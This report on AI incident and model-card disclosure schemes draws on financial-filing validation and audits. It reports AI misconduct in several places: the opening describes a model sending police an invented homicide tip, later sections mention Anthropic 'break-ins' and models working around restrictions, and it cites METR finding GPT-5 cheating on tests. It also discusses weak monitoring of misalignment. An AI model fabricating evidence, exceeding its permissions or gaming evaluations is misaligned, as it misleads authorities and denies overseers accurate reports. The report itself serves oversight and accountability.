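On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

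ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model's tip: "I may have information regarding this case." In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

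Here is how a coder might handle it under the OECD framework and California's law:

| Question | OECD framework | California |
|---|---|---|
| Does it count? | Yes, probably as a hazard | No |
| How severe was it? | Hazard or serious hazard | No severity scale |
| What kind of harm? | Public interest, or "other" | No separate field |
| What part did the AI play? | Direct cause, perhaps with human error | Only what the short description says |
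| Did it involve internal use? | No separate field | Yes, if the developer's own tests count |
| When did it happen? | 18 July (optional) | 18 July |

The OECD total goes up by one, but California's stays the same because the incident fits none of the state's four kinds of event. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer, and this one deceived the police.

The OECD coding isn't obvious either. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but a false tip could send detectives after an innocent person, so "hazard" looks right. Another coder might argue that false evidence in police records already harms the community, which would make it an incident. The type of harm is a required field with no "none" option, so anyone reporting a hazard has to name the harm that might have happened. A scheme should let people mark harm as actual or potential.

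Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) uses the company's own categories. One covers cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in the report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the false tip very well, since nobody had told the model not to submit forms.

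The dates are more informative than any of these labels:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submitted the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic found it in its logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report | 83 |

The date of discovery comes from *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), published by Novaknown, a small news site. The date Anthropic told the police comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

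The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If these dates are right, 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about it. Better monitoring could therefore have shortened the delay by over two months, compared with at most nine days for faster paperwork. A form with a single date would not show how much of the delay came before detection.

Legal deadlines depend on the same distinction. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the 15-day limit had applied here, Anthropic would have had until 13 October. If the limit had run from the date of the tip, the deadline would have passed on 2 August, eight weeks before the company knew there was anything to report. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it favours developers that don't look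 very hard for incidents, so the scheme should publish the time from occurrence to discovery for each developer.

Late discovery also distorts trends. Suppose 20 incidents happen every quarter, and developers discover half of them in the same quarter and half in the next. A chart by date of occurrence will always show 20 for older quarters and 10 for the latest one, so incidents will always appear to have just halved. A chart by date of report avoids that problem, but it jumps whenever a developer searches its old logs. The operator should publish both charts and mark recent quarters as incomplete.

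### Duplicates, corrections and confidential details

At least five outlets covered the Philadelphia tip, and Anthropic published its own report. A database that counted each report as an incident would record at least six. A tagged scheme should give each event one numbered entry, as the AI Incident Database does, and give each report about it a separate code.

It isn't always obvious which reports describe the same event. Anthropic chose not to name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so its report mentions only a police department, while the news stories name Philadelphia. Software could reasonably treat these as two events unless the developer had registered a code and also given it to the police. Without a shared code, software can suggest matches from the model, the date and the type of event, but a person should confirm them. When the operator merges two entries, it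 should keep both so that it can separate them again if the merge was a mistake.

The operator also needs a rule for what counts as one event. It could reasonably count repeated actions with the same cause and victim as one incident, however many test runs they took. Under this rule, Anthropic was right to count three incidents in its July announcement. The form should still record all six runs, because a model that does something four times is more worrying than one that does it once.

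For corrections, the operator should add a new version and keep the old one. The record of Anthropic's break-ins would look like this:

| Version | Published | Incidents | Earliest | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 July 2026 | 3 | April 2026 | First report |
| 2 | 9 September 2026 | 4 | January 2026 | Anthropic searched transcripts it had missed |

The reason matters because the same change in a number can mean that the developer learned something new, the coder ticked the wrong box, or the operator changed a definition. Only the first reflects a change in what people know about the world. If an investigation shows that nothing happened, the entry should stay in the database, marked "withdrawn", so that citations to it still work.

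Some details have to stay private, because a report may reveal an unfixed weakness or identify a victim. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law, and its emergency office will publish annual anonymised summaries from 2027. But the public shouldn't have to wait a year to learn that an event occurred.

The developer could fill in one record and mark each sensitive field as withheld from the public, with a reason and a date for reviewing the decision. The authority would see the whole record, while the public would see the event code, the type, the severity, the three dates and anything else safe to release. Because both versions come from the same record, a correction to one would also appear in the other.

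The public total must include the withheld cases. If an authority receives twelve reports and can describe only seven of them, it should publish a total of twelve and explain that five are confidential. Otherwise the count would fall whenever developers asked for more secrecy. In some cases the month and type of event would be enough to identify the company, since only a handful of developers build the most capable models. The authority could then report several months together, which would make the figures less timely but keep the total correct.

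## Checking disclosures automatically when they are filed

Software can catch some mistakes when a company submits a document, while the person who made them can still fix them. It checks the document against validation rules, each describing something that shouldn't happen in a correct filing, such as a negative number of employees, and shows a message when it finds a violation.

### A sign rule and an addition rule

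The Data Quality Committee's best-known rule has a long list of tags whose values shouldn't be negative. In an example from XBRL US's *Negative Values* (2015), a company tags its accrued and other liabilities at the end of 2012 as minus $400,000. The software then asks three questions:

1. Is the tag on the list? Yes.
2. Is the value below zero? Yes.
3. Does the filing attach a label that would make a negative value legitimate, such as one for an adjustment? No.

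When the automatic check finds a mistake, it produces a message with the tag, value, date and unit. SEC staff (2011) warned filers that looking at the displayed copy of the data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Campbell Pryde, who runs XBRL US, estimates in *XBRL US Data Quality Committee* that about 70% of a typical rule deals with exceptions. For instance, when a group of companies combines its accounts, it subtracts what its subsidiaries owe each other, and that adjustment can properly be a negative liability. The Committee has kept finding more exceptions. It took "Other income" off the list because an insurer's other income can include investment losses. It also removed severance costs because a company that set aside too much for layoffs can later reverse part of the estimate.

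Deleting the minus sign is sometimes the wrong fix. Suppose a company tags a $5 million loss on derivatives as a gain of minus $5 million. The preparer gets a message to use the tag for losses instead. A hurried preparer who only deletes the minus sign will report a $5 million gain, which passes the rule but overstates the result by $10 million.

The addition rule compares a total with the sum of the parts listed for it in the company's own file. *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (XBRL US, 2022) gives an example in which a company reports $16,373,000 of net cash from its operations in the first half of 2021, but the 14 parts add up to $117,309,000.

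Two of those parts are enormous. The company received $54,006,000 from selling mortgage loans and paid out $50,368,000 to make them, but its file tells software to add both. Subtracting the payments means taking them off twice, once to undo the addition and once for the subtraction itself:

117,309,000 − 2 × 50,368,000 = 16,573,000.

That is still $200,000 too high. Subtracting the $100,000 of restricted stock expense as well closes the gap:

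16,573,000 − 2 × 100,000 = 16,373,000.

No other combination of flipped signs gives exactly the reported total, so the total was probably right and the signs on these two lines wrong. Companies normally add stock expense back because it isn't paid in cash, so that line may have had some other problem too. The message doesn't identify the faulty lines, so somebody has to find them.

An addition rule also needs some tolerance for rounding. Two costs of $2.4 million total $4.8 million, but in whole millions the page shows 2 + 2 = 5. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* describes such false alarms as common. Some differences, though, are too large for rounding to explain. In another example from XBRL US, the parts of an operating loss reported as $89,202,000 add up to $89,341,000. If each figure were rounded to the nearest thousand, it would take nearly 300 lines, all rounded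 in the same direction, to produce that $139,000 difference.

### From proposal to warning

A rule usually begins with a complaint from a data user or the FASB. The Committee measures how common the problem is, drafts a rule, tests it on a large sample of filings, asks filing agents to review the results, and then asks for public comments. Between 6 May and 20 June 2026, XBRL US (2026) invited comments on ten new rules for companies using US accounting standards and one for those using international standards.

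The comments can be very specific. One person asked XBRL US to drop a tag for deferred revenue from the sign rule because the reported value was occasionally negative in interim statements, and attached an example.

After the Committee approves a rule, it sets an effective date, usually 60 to 90 days later, according to Pryde (2024). Until then, a filing that breaks the rule isn't necessarily defective. In March 2025, Pryde recommended to SEC staff that rules run for a year before the SEC adopts them, because unusual cases keep turning up.

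The FASB reviews the rules separately, holds its own comment period, and publishes the rules it accepts in a yearly collection. Comments on the 2027 collection closed on 20 November (XBRL US, 2026). Once the SEC has accepted a collection, EDGAR warns any company whose filing breaks a rule in it.

The addition rule took about three years to reach the FASB's collection. The Committee released it in January 2022, it took effect that May, and the FASB had added it by March 2025. XBRL US reported that 148 of the Committee's rules were in effect at that point and that the FASB's 2025 collection had 60. Companies can run the others for free, but doing so is voluntary.

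Three years would be too slow for AI, and so would the FASB's yearly tag updates. But the operator of an AI scheme would have far fewer documents, so it could run a draft rule over every model card it had received and have someone read each flagged case before the rule took effect.

### Did the warnings work?

Errors covered by the Committee's first rules fell 64% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, when the rules took effect. XBRL US reported drops of 70% for large companies and 60% for smaller ones. Comparing the same quarter in both years sensibly keeps the winter rush of annual reports from distorting the result.

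But there was no comparison group, and errors had already been falling as companies gained experience. Suppose there were 1,000 errors in 2015 and experience alone would have removed 20% of them. Then 800 would have remained without the rules, compared with 360 with them, so the rules would have removed 440 of the 800, or 55%. Nobody knows whether 20% is right, but the Committee could estimate the figure from errors that its first rules didn't cover.

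The Committee also changed the test during the period being counted. On 17 February 2016, it removed five tags from the sign rule's list and added several exceptions. If XBRL US counted the 2015 errors with the original list and some of the 2016 errors with the shorter one, part of the drop came from the change. XBRL US didn't explain in its announcement how it handled this.

The Committee has also shown SEC staff graphs in which errors fell each year for the rules that the FASB added to its collection. This is better evidence because the FASB added the rules in different years, so a single event can't easily explain all the drops. Comparing these rules with similar ones that the FASB hadn't added would be better still. In March 2025, the FASB planned to add two of the five rules with the most errors, those on earnings per share and cash-flow presentation, the following year. Two others of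 the five had no date. The Committee could compare the two pairs, though it would have to exclude the one service provider behind most of the cash-flow errors.

Filings under international standards had the highest error rate, even though fewer rules apply to them (Pryde lists 32, compared with 138 for US filings). EDGAR doesn't run the Committee's rules on these filings, and the lack of warnings is a plausible cause of the high error rate. But foreign companies also started tagging later, use more custom tags and, as the Committee suggested, may not know that the checks exist. The SEC could find out fairly quickly how much warnings help by introducing them for a random half of the 32 rules.

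The rules probably reduce the errors they cover, since a clear message about a wrong sign would likely have some effect on the people who received it, but the 64% isn't a good measure of how much.

### When banks couldn't send a faulty report

An EDGAR warning about one of these rules doesn't stop the filing. In 2005, US banking regulators chose a stricter system for call reports, the quarterly financial reports that about 8,200 banks had to submit. The regulators had mostly found errors after a report arrived. Under the new system, they gave their checks to banks and software suppliers, and each bank's own software ran the checks before sending a report. If the sums were wrong, the software wouldn't transmit it.

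The results look very good. They come from *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006), by the FFIEC, the council of regulators that ran the project, and from American Banker's *FDIC Says XBRL-Only Format Is Good Fit for Call Reports*.

| Measure | Old system | New system | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data with correct arithmetic on arrival | 70% | 100% | FFIEC |
| Data that was clean on arrival | 66% | 95% | FFIEC |
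| Reports that were clean four weeks after the quarter ended | 60% | 90% | American Banker |
| Problem filings | 3,300 | 820 | American Banker |

The last two rows are consistent, since 3,300 is about 40% of 8,200 and 820 is 10%. The 100% was inevitable, because banks could no longer file a report with a wrong sum. The rise from 66% to 95% may partly reflect the fact that banks could now attach an explanation to an unusual figure, so some reports may have become "clean" without any change in the numbers.

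It also seems odd that, under the old system, 66% was clean on arrival but only 60% after four weeks. The figures probably differ because American Banker's measure required regulators to have finished their review, while the FFIEC's didn't.

The regulators' analysts finished their work 41 days after the quarter ended instead of 48. This result is more persuasive because nothing in the design guaranteed it. But all of these figures come from the first months of a system whose owners were keen to promote it. Most of the improvement came from blocking faulty reports before they were sent, which regulators could have done with another format.

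The banks' system required a bank to correct wrong sums but let it explain surprising numbers. For example, a bank whose assets had doubled in a year could explain that it had bought another bank. An AI scheme should make the same distinction.

The SEC would have more trouble than bank regulators if it refused filings that failed automatic checks. Every bank fills in the same form, while public companies choose their own layouts and create their own tags, so the checks raise more false alarms. If EDGAR refused a company's filing on deadline day because of a negative value that was correct, the company would have to file late or report a wrong number.

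The SEC does refuse filings over one kind of data, filing-fee information. Since 16 March 2026, EDGAR has generally suspended filings in which this information is incorrect or incomplete, instead of issuing warnings (Federal Register, 2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Remember to Double-Check Filing Fee Exhibits* (2026) notes that the change followed a long phase-in and that companies can submit test filings first. Suspension suits fee data because there are presumably few good reasons for a fee calculation to be wrong.

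An AI scheme could have every rule produce only warnings at first, and begin refusing documents only after a year without a false alarm. The authority should never refuse an incident report. A developer with 24 hours to report a danger to life shouldn't have to spend them correcting errors in a form, so the authority should accept the report and mark the errors for later correction.

### Language models as checkers

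A fixed rule catches only the mistakes someone anticipated. In principle, a language model could read the whole document and flag mistakes that no rule covers.

*FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,102 cases built from the Committee's error messages. The best model at finding wrongly chosen tags found at least one in only 12.42% of cases, with up to 20 guesses. GPT-4o correctly identified which of three structural errors a filing contained 91.82% of the time. When the models had to find a reported value and calculate what it should have been, the best score was 13.86%.

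These models are old now, and the calculation test seems to have been partly impossible. Vladimir Beskorovainyi's *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) examined 332 practice cases from the same collection, released for the FinReason Cup competition. In 132 of them, the figure in the question was missing from the files, so nobody could have scored above about 60%. The original test also had 332 calculation cases. If they were the same ones, the best model got 46 right out of at most 200 it could have answered, or 23%.

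The competition's final round didn't have this problem. Beskorovainyi entered a program without AI that reconstructed three of the Committee's rules. It processed a set of 680 cases in 1.4 seconds and scored 95.29% in the final, against 97.79% for the two winners. This shows that fixed rules are fast and need little computing power, but it isn't a fair comparison of rules and models, because the correct answers came from the rules.

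Beskorovainyi also examined how the competition labelled mistakes. A system had to give both the value in the filing and the value that should have been there. If the judge accepted only the first, it recorded a "calculation error". But in sign-rule cases, the correct value is just the filed value with its sign flipped, so there is almost nothing to calculate.

One of the winners made 14 mistakes on sign-rule cases. The judge labelled all but three of its mistakes as calculation errors, so at least 14 − 3 = 11 of its 12 calculation errors were on those cases. For the other winner, it was at least 12 of 13. Both figures assume that the answers in the final followed the same pattern as all 110 sign-rule cases in the practice set. The systems had probably picked the wrong figure, or tried to add something up when they only had to flip a sign. A team that responded to the label by improving its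 system's arithmetic would therefore fix almost none of these errors.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that arithmetic was rarely the problem. Of 190 wrong answers from AI agents doing financial analysis, 145 had missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and two had errors in arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. In one case, an agent looked at the wrong table and reported that a company's foreign income had fallen by 8.9% when it had risen by 65.6%. A language model sorted the errors and no person checked its work, but the gap is large enough that some misclassification probably wouldn't change the finding.

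One method splits the checking between a language model and ordinary code. The model picks out each number with its period and unit, and quotes the passage it came from. The code discards any quotation that isn't in the source, applies fixed rules to the rest, and can decline to decide. On 600 answers about SEC filings, this method was right in 97.0% of the cases it decided. A language model judging alone was right in 58.0%, and most of its errors came from rejecting 247 correct answers.

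The comparison overstates the combination's advantage, since the judge working alone couldn't see the full filings. Both also used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger judge would probably do much better. But even with excellent models, it makes sense to divide the work between fixed rules and a model. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so a preparer can run it the night before filing and know the result in advance. Possible problems flagged by a model are better sent to a person as questions.

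### Why AI documents have less to add up

Many numbers in financial accounts depend on each other. Assets equal liabilities plus equity, four quarters' results add up to the year's, and the cash-flow total above had 14 parts. If someone mistypes one figure, there is a good chance that a sum will not add up.

A benchmark score usually isn't part of a total, so if a developer prints 47.2% instead of 74.2%, checking sums won't catch the error. Mamirov and colleagues list what a model card should contain, but only a few of the items, such as energy use, are naturally numbers, and those don't add up to a total either.

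A disclosure scheme can make some arithmetic checks possible by requiring slightly more data. Suppose a model answered 1,855 of 2,500 questions correctly. If the card has to include both counts as well as the score, software can calculate 1,855 ÷ 2,500 = 74.2% and flag a score mistakenly entered as 47.2%. Similarly, a developer can report incidents by type along with the total, or scores by subject along with the overall result.

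The number of tasks in a test can be enough to show that a reported score is wrong. On a test of 400 tasks, passing 388 gives 97.0% and passing 389 gives 97.25%, so a score of 97.1% is impossible if the model tried each task once.

### Five rules for AI documents

An operator could begin with these:

| Rule | A mistake it would catch | A legitimate exception | Response after a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
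| A percentage of correct answers lies between 0 and 100 | 7,420% | None | Refuse |
| The model version is in the register, and the test didn't run before that version existed | Last year's score, copied with its date into a new card | None, if developers register versions before testing them | Refuse |
| The score equals correct answers divided by questions asked | 47.2% for 1,855 out of 2,500 | The test gives some questions more weight | Warn |
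| A score in the summary equals the one in the table for the same model, test and settings | A competitor's score in the summary | Rounding | Warn |
| A stated number of items equals the number listed | "Four thresholds" above a list of three | The list is only a selection | Warn |

The range rule is the weakest of the five. It would miss 74.2% entered as 0.742%, because 0.742% is a possible score, but the rule about counts would catch the error. The summary rule has a counterpart in finance, "Caption Value Matches Financial Statement", which XBRL US (2024) listed among the rules proposed for the FASB's 2025 collection. The summary rule would be especially useful for long system cards, whose writers may update a table and forget the summary 80 pages earlier.

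Each message should contain enough information to fix the problem, such as "The score is 47.2%, but 1,855 correct answers out of 2,500 is 74.2%." The developer should be able to reply with an explanation, as banks can, and the scheme should publish the explanation. A false claim would still pass all five rules if its numbers agreed with each other.

The scoring scheme in Mamirov and colleagues' own paper would pass an addition check. Its eight sections are worth 15, 6, 15, 5, 10, 20, 25 and 4 points, which add up to 100, and the points within each section also add up correctly.

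The rule about stated numbers would flag the paper's count of subsections, which is 23 in the text but, in the table,

9 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 9 + 1 = 36.

The figure 23 appears in the abstract and at least three times in the body, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem either. Perhaps someone expanded the table and forgot to update the text. The mismatch matters a little because the paper reports the cost of scoring 50 models, and a reader can't tell whether that meant 50 × 23 = 1,150 judgements or 50 × 36 = 1,800.

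The paper contains another oddity that no simple rule would find. It states that several critical indicators appeared in fewer than half of the model cards, but of the four it gives figures for, only interpretability, at about 20%, is below half. The other low indicators may be among those without a figure in the text, so this may not be a mistake. A language model could usefully flag it for the authors to clarify.

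## Checking whether a well-formed disclosure is true

A developer that invents a benchmark score can pass every automatic check by inventing the number of correct answers to match. To find out whether a disclosure is true, somebody has to compare it with something outside the file. There are three separate comparisons to make:

- A tag check compares the tagged value with what people read on the page.
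- An evidence check compares the page with the records behind it, such as bank statements or the log of a test.
- A completeness check compares what the company published with everything important that it knew.

A model card might report that a model refused 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks. If the preparer tags this as 89%, the card fails the tag check. If the model refused only 91% according to the log, the card fails the evidence check even if the tag matches the card. If the developer also tried longer conversations, in which the model refused 60% of requests, and left that result out, the card fails the completeness check even though every number in it is accurate.

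### How far the sums go

XBRL's validation rules test whether tagged values agree with each other, which catches only some mismatches between the tags and the printed report. Bartley and colleagues checked the tags fully by comparing each filing with the printed report by hand.

*Reclassified to Conform* (2026) checked whether 104,408 totals in US filings equalled the sum of the parts that companies had declared for them. The totals came from 2,826 annual reports by 200 randomly chosen companies. After allowing for rounding and for lines that companies break down further, 89.8% added up. Most of the roughly 10,650 that didn't had a part with no number for that period. Among totals whose parts all had numbers, 98.7% added up.

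A company can also commit fraud while all of these sums still add up. If it records a fake $10 million sale, its revenue and profit go up by $10 million (ignoring tax), and so does the amount customers supposedly owe it. Its assets still equal its liabilities plus its equity, and every tag is correct. Software that reads only the filing can't detect the problem, but an auditor who wrote to the customer to confirm the debt probably would.

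### Who audits the tags

Auditors check US companies' financial statements against evidence, though they work from samples and sometimes miss fraud. When the SEC introduced the tags in 2009, it didn't require auditors to examine them. In 2021, after the move to Inline XBRL, auditors still had to examine only the part that people read, according to CFA Institute. In the first example in this report, an auditor would check that the invented company had revenue of $100 million, but nobody independent had to check that the hidden scale was 6.

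Investors seem to want more assurance on XBRL reports. In a 2016 CFA Institute survey of its members, 77% of respondents wanted some level of assurance on them. *XBRL-based Reports, Audit, Report Quality* (2024), a blog post, also favoured an audit requirement like Europe's.

In the EU, the audit includes the tags, although CFA Institute described the European rules as if it didn't. Deloitte contrasts the EU with the UK, where auditors don't have to check them. Deloitte has a reason to point this out because it sells such checks to UK companies, but XBRL International's *UK delays Audit of iXBRL Tagging* describes the same difference. It adds that how the EU requirement works in practice depends on how each country interprets it.

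An audit report on tags has to make clear whether the opinion covers each fact or only the file overall. An auditor normally gives an opinion on the statements as a whole, and a $2 million mistake is too small to matter in a company with $5 billion of revenue. But someone who uses software to compare a single small item across companies sees only that item, and it may be the one with the mistake.

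Some tags also cover so much text that auditing them is of little use. Accountancy Europe's *Guidance on ESEF Blocktagging* (2022) gives the example of one required tag that covers all the notes to the accounts. An auditor can confirm in seconds that the tag is in the right place, but this doesn't show whether the notes are accurate. A tag around an AI developer's whole explanation of its safeguards would have the same problem.

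There is hardly any evidence on whether auditing the tags reduces errors. According to XBRL International, European regulators examined the tagging of 613 companies and took action against about 80 of them (13%), mostly by requiring corrections in future reports. They found wrong tags, overly broad tags and figures with no tag. So audits haven't eliminated errors, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them. The 13% isn't an error rate, because a regulator can find a mistake and decide it isn't worth pursuing.

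IRIS CARBON, a tagging company, partly blames a decline in quality on the lack of compulsory audits in countries like the UK. But in its analysis, Denmark, an EU country, had the most discrepancies, with at least one in nearly every report. About three-quarters of the Danish errors were technical faults or breaches of the XBRL specification, many of which good software could find more cheaply than an accountant could.

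The UK and Ireland would make a better test. Their listed companies use much the same tags, but only Irish companies need an auditor to check them. A researcher could compare random samples of tagged filings from both countries with the printed reports, ideally including some years before the EU requirement began.

### When companies write for software

Companies can also change what they write once they know that software is reading it. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2020), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues used the SEC's download logs to estimate how much of a company's readership was software. When a company's expected machine readership was one standard deviation higher, its filings were 0.24 standard deviations easier for software to process.

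That change is harmless, but companies also adjusted their wording. In 2011 two finance researchers published a list of words that sound negative in financial reports, and investors' programs began to count them. Companies whose reports had many machine readers then used fewer words from that list relative to negative words from an older, general dictionary.

Larger companies attract more programs and have more staff to polish their reports, which could explain some of this. But general polishing should have reduced both kinds of negative word, and it's hard to see why it would begin just when the list came out. So the study is fairly good evidence that companies write for the software. It doesn't show that they misreported anything, since a company can describe a failed product accurately without using the word "failure".

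Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Use of Volume of Financial Items in 10-K Reports*, studied what companies leave out of their annual reports. They examined 106,831 reports from 1976 to 2011 using Compustat, a commercial database with 440 items that could apply to an industrial company. For each report, they calculated the share of applicable items that had a value and compared it with that year's average for the company's industry. The share averaged 78% across all reports.

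Companies with unusually few items tended to do worse the next year. A shortfall of one standard deviation (about 5 percentage points) was associated with a drop in earnings equal to about 4% of the median company's earnings. Items missing from the income statement accounted for nearly all of this association, which was much stronger among companies that were losing money.

Investors apparently didn't notice in time. Over the following year, shares in the companies that reported the most income-statement items returned about 4.5 percentage points more than shares in those that reported the fewest, after the researchers controlled for other ways of managing earnings.

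The paper also reports a drop in cash flow equal to 7.76% of the median, but this looks like a slip. The calculation multiplies the effect, 0.036, by 0.163, although the standard deviation in the paper's own table is 0.051. With 0.051, the drop is

0.036 × 0.051 ≈ 0.0018,

or about 2.4% of the median. The smaller sample for cash flow may have had a somewhat different standard deviation, but probably not one three times as large. An evidence check exists to find this sort of mistake, and no check on the format would.

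Companies with more items did not do worse, as we would expect if managers were burying bad news under extra detail. A harder explanation to dismiss is that struggling companies have less to report. A company that shuts a product line, for example, may have fewer items and lower profits without hiding anything. The result held after the researchers controlled for restructuring, mergers, size and the number of business segments, but such controls never capture everything. An item may also be blank because of how Compustat's staff recorded the report.

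These data end in 2011, just as the smallest companies were starting to tag. They are evidence that companies omit bad news, but not that tagging causes the omissions. Companies seem to omit figures even under detailed accounting rules, and most AI developers have far more freedom in what they disclose.

### Picking the best result, and failing to get it again

A company can report AI test results selectively without lying. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants have random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the top variant's lead would be genuine, but a reader who sees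 only its score can't tell that 26 others were tested.

Published scores can also be hard to reproduce. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, got about 10% when it tested the released model the following April. OpenAI's figure could still have been accurate. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used a stronger set-up, more computing power or different problems, and the released model differed from the one announced. Even so, a customer who relied on the announced score would have expected too much of the released model.

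For nearly all the scores that Reuel and colleagues examined, nobody had published a second result to compare.

A score can match the log exactly and still mislead, because the model may have cheated. When METR tested GPT-5, an AI system that read the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An examiner who only counted correct answers would have missed them.

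### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing AI has to an audit. They examine Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company explains why it thinks catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. In the August edition, the argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 2 is that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Checking the tag on Claim 3 would confirm only that the wording was copied correctly.

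Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method but kept all its conclusions.

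METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but even a careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

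So METR examined the argument and did part of a completeness check by comparing the public report with the internal one. It couldn't do much of an evidence check because it didn't see the records behind the internal report. If Anthropic's staff had misread a log, METR would probably have repeated the mistake.

An earlier review shows why the underlying data matter. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report that covered whether AI could automate research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model and, in its summary, counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Based on the report alone, METR would likely have disagreed.

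METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what Anthropic's report was like when METR received it. That is an improvement on the 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions. Fixing a report's faults before readers see them improves the report, but readers then learn less about how carefully the company works.

In November, METR published two documents after a much deeper look at automated research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the pace of research more widely. Here is how that assessment compares with the October review:

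| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal report | Extensive non-public data as well |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What it redacted from METR's text | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What the public got | The whole review | The main conclusions, some evidence, and a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss |

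METR had a much better basis for its conclusions in November, but readers could check less of its reasoning. If an evaluator sees few of a company's secrets, the company has little to redact, so "no redactions" isn't necessarily a good sign. A reader needs to know both what the evaluator saw and what the company removed.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic found the transcripts that revealed the fourth break-in while collecting material to share with METR.

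### Making silence informative

Companies get away with omitting bad news partly because outsiders can't tell whether there is any. Cheng and colleagues cite the standard theory of why this happens, and it applies well to AI tests.

Suppose 100 developers each have one model, and half of the models would fail a safety test. Sixty developers run the test. The 30 whose models pass publish the results, and the 30 whose models fail publish nothing. The other 40 developers never run the test, and 20 of their models would have failed. A customer sees 70 blank fields and can work out, at best, that 50 of those models, or 71%, would fail, but can't tell which developers know about a failure.

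Now suppose every developer has to enter something. Forty enter "not tested" and thirty enter "withheld". Half of the untested models would fail the test, as would all the models with withheld scores. The customer learns a lot from these entries, even though no developer has published another score.

A scheme would need about five values:

| Value | When a developer uses it | What an examiner looks for |
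|---|---|---|
| Reported | It ran the test and gives the result | The test log |
| Not tested | It never ran the test on this version of the model | No runs in its records |
| Withheld | It has a result but won't publish it, and gives a reason | Whether the reason applies |
| Abandoned | It started the test but stopped, or threw out the result | When it stopped, and what the score was by then |
| Not applicable | The test makes no sense for this model | Whether that is true |

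The "abandoned" option is included because a developer could otherwise stop a test that was going badly and enter "not tested". A developer can still enter "not tested" dishonestly, but that is riskier than leaving a blank, because the developer's own records or a former employee could disprove the false statement, and in some places it may carry legal penalties.

These values apply only to tests on the operator's list, so they wouldn't have revealed Meta's 26 other variants. For that, the developer would also need to report on the card how many variants it tried and how it chose one.

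### Evidence files and repeat tests

For each reported result, a developer could keep a file with the evidence. The process would go like this:

1. Before the test, the developer registers the model version, the settings and a run number.
2. The testing software saves every question, answer and mark, including those from failed runs.
3. It calculates the file's fingerprint.
4. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it.
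5. The developer publishes the signed fingerprint in the model card and gives the file to an examiner, or keeps it until one asks.

If the examiner calculates the same fingerprint, the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it. A developer can still sign invented answers, but it would have to invent thousands of them before publication and hope that nobody repeated the test. The run numbers help reveal selective reporting, because an examiner who receives runs 1, 2 and 5 will ask about 3 and 4.

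Repeating a sample of the questions tests whether the file is real. If a card reports 74.2% and an examiner tries 200 randomly chosen questions, the standard error is

√(0.742 × 0.258 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.031,

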